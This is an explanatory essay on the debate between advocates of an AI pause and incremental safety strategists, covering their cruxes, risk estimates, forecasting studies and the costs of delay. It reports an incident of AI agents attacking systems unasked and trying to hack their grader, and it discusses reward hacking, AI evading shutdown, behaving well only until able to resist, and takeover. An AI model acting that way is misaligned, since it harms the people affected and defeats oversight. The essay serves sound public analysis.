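# What Divides Advocates of an AI Pause from Incremental AI Safety Strategists

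## Who are the two sides, and what is a crux?

Both sides of the debate over an AI pause believe that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction. Pause advocates want a law or treaty to halt the development of frontier AI, the most capable models, either for a fixed time or until someone shows that it is safe to continue. Incrementalists want to make AI safer step by step while development continues, through research, outside evaluation, company policy and regulation. Both groups worry most about superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than the best humans at almost every intellectual task. They also worry about alignment, which means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend.

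The argument drew wide public attention in 2023. In September 2026, several heads of AI companies began calling for a slowdown, according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, published his own plan for slower progress that month but still rejects a pause. Some people who welcome much of his plan want AI research stopped as soon as possible.

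### Why agreement about the danger settles so little

A crux is a belief that, if reversed, would change a person's conclusion about what to do. For example, someone might oppose a halt because they believe China would keep developing AI and overtake the United States. That belief is a crux if a verified treaty with China would persuade them to support a halt, but not if they would still object that a halt delays cures for cancer.

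Many heated disagreements are not cruxes. In 2023 an anonymous researcher at a major AI company wrote that becoming far more optimistic or pessimistic about alignment would not change their opinion of a pause, because what matters is whether pausing leads to a better outcome than carrying on. The researcher also doubted that campaigners could win a blanket pause, but said this doubt was not a crux either.

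People who think AI is very dangerous have reason to look for alternatives to the present course, but not to expect any particular alternative to work. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing for himself, separates three abilities that safe development depends on: making progress in safety techniques, evaluating risk, and restraining capabilities when safety requires it. Two people who fear extinction equally can disagree about which of these abilities are achievable. Someone who thinks governments will never manage restraint will focus entirely on safety techniques, while someone who thinks the techniques are decades away has few options besides restraint.

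### The range of positions

The strictest position is an indefinite prohibition by treaty. Signatories of the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* want a ban with no end date, and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety groups, have drafted an agreement that could postpone superintelligence for decades. In *Against SURA*, the essayist Scott Alexander (2026) uses "Plan A" to mean a global pause, ideally lasting decades, during which researchers would work on alignment or on raising human intelligence.

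Others want a pause now and would negotiate the treaty during the pause. Eli Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, takes this view on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress.

A conditional pause would begin only when signs of danger appear. Alek Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, describes a popular version in which a company must argue convincingly that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must halt development if outside auditors find the argument weak. Westover, who also writes for the AI Futures Project, thinks the halt would come too late. He compares the approach to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver thought.

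The condition for a pause can also depend on what rivals do. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes that a single company stop its capability research, move the staff to alignment and product work, and resume training if nobody else follows. Alexander's fallback, "Plan C", is for a world in which the global pause has failed. The companies that take alignment seriously would stop together for as long as their lead over less careful rivals lasted, and use that time for safety research on models at the brink of superintelligence. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that this amounts in practice to accelerating, because the careful companies must first build the lead they plan to use. In a reply quoted in Ben Pace's *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026), Alexander says that his first choice remains a mutual pause that includes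 governments, and his second is a pause among the careful companies. So Alexander holds two of these positions, depending on what the rest of the world does.

Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies, the firms that develop the most capable models, signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not ask for a slowdown itself.

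Finally, some people want safety work with no slowdown. The policy analyst Dean Ball prefers practical measures that make incremental improvements. The pseudonymous wolajacy (2026) takes a more drastic position in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, accepting a moderate risk of extinction and still opposing any pause, arguing that investment would collapse and humanity might never build superintelligence.

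These positions are not sharply separated. Signatories of Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a campaign led by online video creators, call for "a global slowdown through international agreements", which a person could support whether they favor pacing or a treaty-backed halt.

### From the 2023 letter to the superintelligence statement

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model. Two months later the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, released a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *New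 Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the statement didn't commit them to any particular law or action.

That autumn, Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate about pausing on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. The participants all thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible and whether it would help. In *Pause For Thought*, Alexander sorted their views into five positions.

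None of the participants would defend the six-month "simple pause" that the open letter had requested, though many of them had signed the letter. Companies needed more than six months to prepare their next big training run, so the pause might change nothing. If it did delay them, chips would keep improving in the meantime, and companies would then advance all at once, a problem called compute overhang. China might also catch up. A "surgical pause" was meant to avoid these problems by starting just before dangerous AI arrives, when researchers have the best models to study, and by staying shorter than the lead over rivals. The anonymous company researcher argued for something similar, triggered by tests of a model's abilities.

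David Manheim and Thomas Larsen favoured a "regulatory pause", which would last until governments had set up an agency to examine frontier models. Rob Bensinger thought that was too weak and defended a "total stop". He argued that a regulator is little use if an AI system can deceive its examiners or is dangerous even inside the laboratory where they test it. Nora Belrose opposed any pause. She thought alignment was going fairly well and expected a pause to push research into illegal laboratories and less careful countries.

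People move from one of these positions to another mostly because their predictions change. Someone who comes to believe that AI systems will fool their examiners has a reason to move from Manheim's position to Bensinger's, even if they value human lives and medical progress as much as before. Manheim wrote after the debate that Belrose had convinced him that the great majority of the differences were about predictions, not values, and that he hoped evidence would in time bring people together. The debate itself was weak evidence for that hope, since by Alexander's account most participants posted their essays and then left the discussion.

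The Future of Life Institute made a different request in its Statement on Superintelligence, released on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). The statement's signatories want governments to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and the public strongly supports going ahead. It sets no six-month limit and does not mention GPT-4. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who was President Obama's national security adviser. The statement had passed 50,000 signatures according to CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, and the institute later reported 71,390.

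People disagreed at once about what they were being asked to sign. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, a signatory, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (Chase Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Mowshowitz, who also signed, read it as a prohibition on projects that might plausibly produce superintelligence, which would leave ordinary AI development alone.

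Ball saw something much larger, arguing that any real version of the prohibition would need a global body with enormous power, which few people would want to sign up to. He said he would have kept quiet about a statement that superintelligence should never exist. He objected to the words about waiting for safety, because he could not see how the research needed to establish safety would proceed under the ban. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, answered that people rightly demanded an end to child labour before anyone had settled the legal definition of a child. Ball replied that child labour laws are far easier to put into practice. Their disagreement is partly about enforcement and partly, as Ball noted, about what superintelligence would be like.

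### Two camps or two plans?

Tegmark thought the statement had exposed a split that the 2023 sentence on extinction risk had hidden. In his account, people in Camp A believe superintelligence is inevitable, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so their own company or country should build it first and safely. People in Camp B believe nobody should race to build it. He had invited the chief executives of all the American frontier companies to sign the statement, and none did. He also thought Camp A leaned towards voluntary commitments and Camp B towards binding standards like those for medicines.

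Readers of his post on the forum LessWrong raised several objections, including that asking people which side they are on would harden two groups that might otherwise keep talking. Defenders of the division replied that the groups want different things with very different results, and that a friendly alliance hides this. An OpenAI employee gave a different reason for declining to sign, saying that a prohibition nobody can define might drive development into secrecy, where it would be more dangerous.

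The strongest objection to dividing people into two camps came from a commenter who fits neither. This person wanted to try hard for global coordination and invest in safety in case coordination fails, but didn't want a relatively responsible company to stop on its own. These views are consistent, because a treaty binds careless companies as well as careful ones, whereas a lone stop removes only the careful company from the race. Irving's proposal is meant to address this worry, since his company would start again if the others ignored the stop.

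Another writer suggested talking about plans instead of camps. Plan 1 is to win an international agreement that stops the race, and to build superintelligence safely later. Plan 2 is to make the arrival of superintelligence go well even if the race continues. One person can support both, and a community can divide the work between them. The writer believed that far more money was going into Plan 2, and that extra work on Plan 1 was therefore valuable even to people who thought it less likely to succeed.

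This framing is more accurate about individuals, but it makes the conflict look milder than it is. Commenters pointed out that when many experts work on Plan 2, outsiders may infer that the danger is manageable, which weakens the case for stopping. Someone who expects the race to continue may also want the careful companies to develop AI faster, which is the opposite of what Plan 1 needs. Still, people who argue about how to divide effort sometimes change their views. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026), two writers exchanged drafts in private until neither wanted to revise further, and reported that their positions had converged a good deal.

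### Where things stood in December 2026

Amodei thought that slowing AI down in 2023 made little sense. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) explains that the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones, so the extra time had no clear use. Two things changed his mind. First, AI progress sped up sharply from about the summer of 2026, mainly because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then speeds up the next round. Second, in an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems without being asked to and tried to hack the grader that evaluated their performance. The incident did little damage, but Amodei feared what a more capable swarm with the same faults could do within six to twelve months.

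He proposed three steps in his September essay. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are independent outsiders with employee-like access. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, to the extent that anyone can verify their compliance. He wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

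On 30 November he followed this with five principles for legislation, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, gives the details:

1. Companies must assess the risks each time they start to train a new frontier model or deploy one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations must test frontier models, and the government may block a release, or even internal training, that poses an unacceptable risk.
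3. Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators.
4. A speed limit must prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its successors without human involvement. One means is a waiting period, a required delay before a new model may help to develop later ones.
5. The law must moderate the rate at which capabilities advance across the industry.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period of its own and moved the training of its next model from November to January.

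This goes far beyond company self-regulation, and it includes a conditional halt, since a government that can block a training run can stop a company from going further. Yet Amodei still calls a general stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thinks it undesirable because authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and it is possible to build it safely. He then adds, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", which makes these beliefs a crux in the exact sense.

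Lifland replied for the AI Futures Project the next day. He supports the risk assessments, the outside testing, the embedded evaluators and the government's power to block, and he asks for a longer waiting period than the 60 to 90 days Amodei suggests. They disagree about how much these measures can achieve. Amodei believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and Lifland takes him to mean that slowing down at home would probably be enough. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so the United States would need China's agreement.

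The AI Futures Project therefore wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks fail and the Chinese government seems determined to race regardless, the group thinks the United States should resume development as slowly as it can without losing. The group would then be recommending something close to pacing, but unlike Amodei, it wants to try a halt first.

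Mowshowitz, too, supports much of the proposed legislation. But in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), he calls Anthropic's own standard of safety "woefully inadequate" and so sees little gain in rivals copying it. Tegmark's contrast between voluntary promises and binding rules no longer separates the sides, because Amodei, Lifland and Mowshowitz all want binding law.

### How the cruxes fit together

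A simple inequality, offered purely as an illustration, shows how people with the same fear can reach opposite conclusions. Pressing for a halt is worthwhile if

f × (p − q) > (1 − f) × b + f × c

Here f is the chance that the campaign succeeds, p is the risk of catastrophe without a halt, and q is the risk after one. The added risk from a failed or partial halt, such as a less careful developer taking the lead, is b. The harm from waiting is c, in the same units, so a value of 0.01 means that the person considers the delay as bad as one extra percentage point of catastrophic risk. The left side is the expected gain from trying, and the right side is the expected harm.

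| | Very worried person | Less worried person |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without a halt (p) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Risk after a halt (q) | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Chance of success (f) | 0.05 | 0.3 |
| Risk added by failure (b) | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Cost of waiting (c) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected gain | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Expected harm | 0.029 | 0.010 |
| Conclusion | Declines | Advocates a halt |

The very worried person thinks catastrophe is as likely as not and that a successful halt would lower the risk by 0.3, which is more than half of it. But they give a halt only a 5% chance of success, so the expected gain from campaigning for one is 0.015. The expected harm is 0.95 × 0.03, or 0.0285, from failure, plus 0.0005 from waiting. Because the harm exceeds the gain, this person doesn't campaign. The less worried person thinks the danger is a fifth as large and that a successful halt would lower it by only 0.05. They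 give a halt a 30% chance of success, so the expected gain is again 0.015. The expected harm is 0.007 from failure plus 0.003 from waiting, or 0.01 in total, so this person campaigns for a halt.

The same arithmetic shows which estimates are cruxes. Rearranged, the condition is that f must exceed b ÷ (p − q + b − c). For the very worried person the threshold is about 0.094, so evidence that a campaign had a 10% chance of success instead of 5% would change the conclusion. Halving b to 0.015 would also be just enough. Greater fear matters much less, since p would have to rise from 0.5 to above 0.78 with everything else fixed. The less worried person would give up the campaign if its chance of success fell below 0.2, or if the harm from waiting rose from 0.01 to 0.03.

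Real positions fit these terms fairly well. Amodei's case against a pause touches nearly all of them: "infeasible" means a low f, authoritarian states building AI first is a large b, the great benefits are a large c, and his confidence that careful developers can build AI safely means a halt would gain less. Lifland expects a large gain from a long slowdown. The early pause is meant to raise f by impressing China, and the fallback plan is meant to keep b small. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, considers the stakes of over-regulation minuscule compared with those of doing too little, which makes c very small. For wolajacy, c is the largest number in the calculation. The commenter who wanted a treaty but not a unilateral stop assigns different values of b to the two campaigns.

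The variables are not independent. A longer halt may lower q while raising c, and a stricter treaty may protect better but be harder to win. Some people would also refuse to make the calculation. Mowshowitz, answering Alexander in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026), starts from the view that people helping to build something that might kill everyone should stop unless they have a very good reason to continue. He then calls building such a thing "deontologically evil", meaning wrong as an act whatever its expected results. For someone who holds that view without exceptions, no value of f would justify joining in.

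## How likely is catastrophe, and why do the estimates differ?

Published estimates of the risk of catastrophe from AI range from about one in a thousand to more than one in two. Some of that range reflects real disagreement, and the rest arises because forecasters consider different events (extinction, or only a loss of human control), cover different periods, and make different assumptions about what people will do in the meantime.

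### What the recent numbers refer to

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing the leading companies of gambling with people's lives. The resignation post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed Coxon and added his own estimate of the chance of extinction from future AI systems. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and worries about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement.

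Other researchers gave figures over the next two months. Irving (2026), a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, gives a number in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* but says it is not precise. He means it to convey that the basic debates about AI are unresolved and will probably stay so until it is too late to change course. Alex Turner, formerly of Google DeepMind, gave an estimate at a summit in October, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity* (2026). In Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September, gave two figures for the chance of a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans. The table also includes older figures that Axios collected from Geoffrey Hinton and Dario Amodei, and the phrase Amodei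 used in his November essay.

| Who | Event | Period | Assumption about what people do | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Human extinction | Ten years | None stated | Over 10% |
| Irving | Everyone dies | None stated, but actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide it | None stated | About 50% |
| Turner | AI kills humanity | Ten years | "It depends on what we do next" | One in three |
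| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | None stated | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Developers go full speed ahead | Significantly above 10% |
| Hinton | Human extinction | None stated | None stated | 10–20% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | None stated | 25% |
| Amodei, 2026 | The risks of AI in general | None stated | Developers and governments make the right choices | "Very small" |

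Amodei's two estimates are compatible, because the present course could carry a one-in-four risk of something terrible while better choices could remove nearly all of that risk.

Hubinger's and Christiano's figures look alike, but Hubinger's covers ten years and Christiano's covers one. If a 10% risk recurred independently every year for a decade, the total would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Christiano doesn't claim that the risk will recur this way. He worries about the arrival of superintelligence, which he gives about a one-in-three chance of happening within a year if nobody slows down. If the danger comes from that arrival, a takeover risk above 10% means humans would lose control in at least three out of ten cases where superintelligence came that soon. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view, over no fixed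 period, as a 50% chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

Takeover and extinction are also different events, and even well-informed people confuse them. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), the host introduces Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project as someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone within a few years. Kokotajlo replies that he doesn't expect everyone to be dead in a couple of years, but thinks misaligned AIs will probably be in charge by then unless the companies slow down substantially.

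### An attempt to find the cruxes

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, a generalist with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, gave 0.38%. Neither group changed its estimate much after months of discussion, and some readers suspected that the superforecasters had never properly heard the case for worrying about AI.

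The institute tested that suspicion in April and May 2023 and published the results the next year in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues. The study was an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find the evidence that would change their minds. The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, many of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

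The project lasted eight weeks. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which they tried to summarise each other's views. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, or questions whose answers would change a forecast. The organisers turned the most promising into questions that would mostly have answers by 2030. Participants then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened. An existential catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept either the human population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

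By the end, the sceptics' median estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. The arguments contributed little even to this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said this was because of how governments and the public had begun to respond to AI risk. Each side could describe the other's best arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain much of the gap.

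The best crux was whether METR, a group that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown. The table shows how the answers to several questions would change the disagreement on average, for the median of the 121 pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. The last column uses a logarithmic scale.

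| Event by 2030 | Sceptics' median chance | Concerned group's median chance | Expected effect on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 1% | 25% | 5.35% smaller |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | 2% | 11.5% | 2.11% smaller |
| Developers try to disable an AI that cost at least $10 million because it sought power | 5% | 30% | 2.01% smaller |
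| The compute needed for top performance falls a hundredfold within a month | 2% | 15% | 1.43% smaller |
| An enforced international agreement pauses AI capabilities research for six months | 3% | 5% | 1.48% larger |
| Experts chosen by the concerned group accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 5% | 1.95% larger |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 20% | 10.33% larger |

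Even the best crux would narrow the disagreement only slightly, as the pair behind the first row shows. The sceptic put the risk at 0.2% and the concerned participant at 22.9%, a gap of 22.7 percentage points. If METR found the dangerous abilities, both would become more worried and the gap would grow to about 30.3 points. If it didn't, the gap would shrink to 19.2. Combining the pair's forecasts gives a 22% chance that METR finds the abilities, so the expected gap is 0.22 × 30.3 + 0.78 × 19.2, or about 21.6 points, roughly one point less than at the start. Rosenberg and colleagues give a reduction of 1.2 points, apparently because they applied the percentage from their logarithmic scale to the ordinary gap.

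Answers to the questions at the bottom of the table would drive people further apart because they matter to only one side. If the five alignment researchers don't become more optimistic, the median concerned participant's estimate would rise to 32%, while the median sceptic's would stay at 0.1%. For each group, the most informative question was whether people it already trusted would change their minds.

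The longer-term forecasts explain more of the disagreement. Both groups expected AI to outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, with the sceptics putting the chance at 90% and the concerned participants at 88%. They also gave similar chances that AI would severely harm humanity at some point in the next thousand years (30% for the sceptics, 40% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned participants reasoned from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived.

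The organisers chose these 22 people because they disagreed strongly, so the results are weak evidence of how opinion is spread among experts. The small effect of each crux is also partly a matter of arithmetic, because it would be inconsistent for someone who puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% to expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate above 1%.

### What later panels found

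The institute now gathers forecasts every month from a much larger group. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the experts' median estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks.

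| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of a catastrophe of this size by 2100. The experts surveyed in 2026 were therefore no more alarmed, even when they assumed rapid progress. But the two groups were different people answering under different conditions, and the 2026 survey closed before that autumn's arguments.

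Surveys of ordinary AI researchers give similar figures. In 2023, AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed thousands of people who publish in the field, asked about outcomes like human extinction in four different ways. Its *FAQ* reports a median answer of 5% on three versions and 10% on the other. The individuals who make headlines mostly give much higher estimates. People who already fear AI are more likely to choose a career in AI safety and to speak publicly about extinction, so their estimates are a poor guide to what the whole field believes. They may still be right, since they have spent longer on the question than most researchers.

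### Will stronger AI behave like today's?

Kokotajlo's discussion with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, focused mostly on how soon superintelligence will arrive. Patel identified another important crux, which is how AIs that vastly outnumber and outthink humans will treat humans, and how much it matters that current AIs seem mostly nice. The conversation covered whether superintelligence will be more like descendants or invaders, whether AIs will care about humans by default, and whether they will become less nice as they gain power. Someone could believe that today's models care about people and still expect them to stop caring once they no longer depend on human approval.

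Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the case for pessimism in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They begin with the fact that developers don't write a model's goals by hand. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model's behaviour scores well, and it keeps whatever drives produce good scores, which may not be the ones the developers wanted. Evolution similarly selected humans for passing on their genes, but it gave them desires for sweet food and sex, and they later invented artificial sweeteners and contraception.

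A weak AI with odd drives will mostly behave as its trainers hope, because it has few other ways to satisfy those drives. A far more capable one has many more options, and some will satisfy its drives better than serving people does. Almost any goal is also easier to reach with more resources and no interference, so an AI could harm people without hating them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares describes very smart systems rearranging the world for "their own weird purposes", with humans dying as a side effect. He thinks the early signs of such drives are already visible, and that an AI trying to escape from a laboratory seems almost cute today only because it isn't close to succeeding.

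Part of a good reply is that the comparison with evolution understates what developers can do. Unlike evolution, developers can test a mind for the wrong goals and retrain it. They also train models on an enormous record of human thought and reward considerate behaviour directly. If this mostly produces considerate models now, perhaps training instils consideration, and a more capable model will better understand what it involves.

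In arguments with Soares, Christiano has said that even an AI with largely alien goals may care about humans a little, as humans care a little about many weaker creatures. Sparing humanity would take only a tiny share of the resources a superintelligence could reach, so a little might be enough. Soares objects that an AI could have a slight preference involving humans without preferring that actual humans live as they want. Christiano's argument is about whether an AI takeover would kill everyone, and he thinks a takeover itself is quite likely.

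The good behaviour of current models is evidence against the strongest version of the pessimistic argument, which implies that training is likely to miss its target badly. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. In an interview published by Reed, Irving points out that all evidence on whether alignment plans work comes from models that are still worse than humans in important respects. Nobody has observed how a model behaves when it could overpower the people testing it. Christiano expects better grading of models' work, and fixes for "reward hacks" (tricks that earn a high score without doing the task), to help for the next few generations of models. But he gives no single current approach better than even odds of controlling superintelligence.

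Few people are better placed than Hubinger to see how well current models behave. He considers them low-risk but does not extend that judgement to their successors. According to Fortune (2026), he said Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and isn't clearly on track to get one.

### Would there be a warning?

Many sceptics in the 2023 collaboration thought that extinction would require a long series of failures in a short time, and that society would react to the early ones. Some of the experts surveyed in 2026 similarly expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before any catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage, more than ten times the chance they gave to the larger catastrophe by the same date, even under rapid progress. By these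 estimates, a serious accident without a global disaster is more likely than not.

Those who expect sudden failure accept that accidents will happen but think they will stop being informative. An AI that understands it can still be shut down has a reason to behave well, whatever its goals, and that reason vanishes when it becomes strong enough to resist. Its behaviour could therefore change suddenly even if its abilities grew smoothly. Yudkowsky and Soares add that developers get no second attempt after this point, so they couldn't rely on the trial and error that made other technologies safe. Christiano, whose worry is more practical, doubts that AI companies' risk assessment and governance are good enough for them to notice serious problems and respond in time.

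Each side can cite the 2026 incident in which a swarm of OpenAI agents attacked computer systems. It was a small failure that came before any large one and helped persuade Amodei to support pacing, as the gradual view predicts. But it shows only that people can learn from an AI too weak to do much harm. Even a test that finds dangerous abilities can be hard to interpret. If METR had found such abilities by 2030, some concerned participants in the collaboration would have become more worried, because powerful AI would be closer, while others would have become less worried, because the finding would show that testers could catch such abilities in time.

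### Does the risk depend on what developers do?

These forecasters all think the risk depends on people's choices, but they disagree about which choices change it. Yudkowsky and Soares think the choice that matters is whether anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, and they expect a careful company to fail almost as surely as a careless one. Amodei thinks the way companies build it can make nearly all the difference. Kokotajlo thinks the speed of development matters most.

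A single estimate of the probability of catastrophe is hard to interpret because it includes a guess about what people will do. Someone who thinks AI is deadly but expects governments to stop it could give the same number as someone who thinks AI is fairly safe. One participant in the collaboration went from 60% to 30%, partly because a slowdown or stop had come to seem more likely. Using that lower figure to argue against a halt would be a mistake, since it partly reflects greater hope that one will happen.

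The most useful quantity for deciding policy is the difference in risk with and without a halt, which is p − q in the earlier inequality. The 2026 panel comes closest to measuring it, putting the risk by 2100 at 10% under rapid progress and 2% under slow progress. But the eight-point difference doesn't measure the effect of a halt. Progress in the slow scenario may be slow because AI turned out to be hard to improve, whereas under a halt governments would be holding back companies that know how to go faster.

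### Similar estimates, opposite policies

People who give similar probabilities of catastrophe often want different policies, so the probabilities don't fully explain the disagreement. Hinton puts the risk of extinction at 10–20% and signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Elon Musk has put the risk from AI as high as 20%, but he runs a company that trains frontier models and didn't sign. Amodei's estimate of 25% is close to Turner's of one in three, but Amodei long opposed slowing down and still rejects a pause, while Turner wants the companies to slow their largest training runs.

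Coxon and Hubinger are an even closer comparison, since they worked at the same company and agree in public about the danger. Coxon left and called for a coordinated slowdown, suggesting that this might require a temporary ban on improving AI capabilities, according to The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*. Hubinger stayed, saying he believes Anthropic is trying its best. He could still favour a ban, but a difference in their estimates of extinction risk can't explain why Coxon resigned and he didn't.

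People's estimates of the probability of catastrophe predict their recommendations better at the extremes. Irving, who puts it at 50%, wants a pause now, and Yudkowsky and Soares, who are nearly certain of disaster, want development stopped. Someone who puts it at one in a thousand has much less reason to accept the drawbacks of a halt. Many of the best-known people in the debate give estimates between about 10% and 35%, a range in which the estimate is a poor predictor of what someone will recommend.

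Very different estimates don't always lead to different policies, either. One of the sceptics in the collaboration wrote that a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying should get the same response as a 25% chance, because both are "too damn high".

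## What would waiting cost, and could a halt become permanent?

A halt would have downsides even if it worked as its advocates hope. People would go on dying of diseases that more capable AI might cure, the economy would grow more slowly, and the world would spend longer exposed to dangers that better AI might reduce. If the halt never ended, humanity would lose the benefits of more capable AI permanently, and some opponents of a pause fear this far more than a delay.

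### Deaths, growth and other dangers

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) points out that about 170,000 people die every day. That is about 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the world's population. He expects a superintelligence that does what people intend to cure diseases and reverse ageing, so he counts these deaths among the harms of not having it. Not all of them could be blamed on a halt, because some deaths have causes that no technology will remove, and doctors and scientists could keep using existing AI models.

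For someone who counts only people now alive, this puts the cost of waiting (c in the earlier inequality) at no more than about 0.0075 per year of a halt. The less worried person in that example would stop campaigning once c reached 0.03, so they could support a halt of about four years but not much longer.

Lost growth is harder to price. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) models an AI company over the period in which its models go from automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts. The company divides its compute, the computing power that trains and runs its models, between serving customers, building better models and safety research. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. In the alternative, the company does safety research first and then follows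 the same development path up to a year late, which lowers the chance of catastrophe to 8%. Customers lose all the value they would have gained from the company's services in the first two years, but only 13% of the five-year total. If safety research is as productive as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, customers lose 4.1% under the version of this plan that affects them least.

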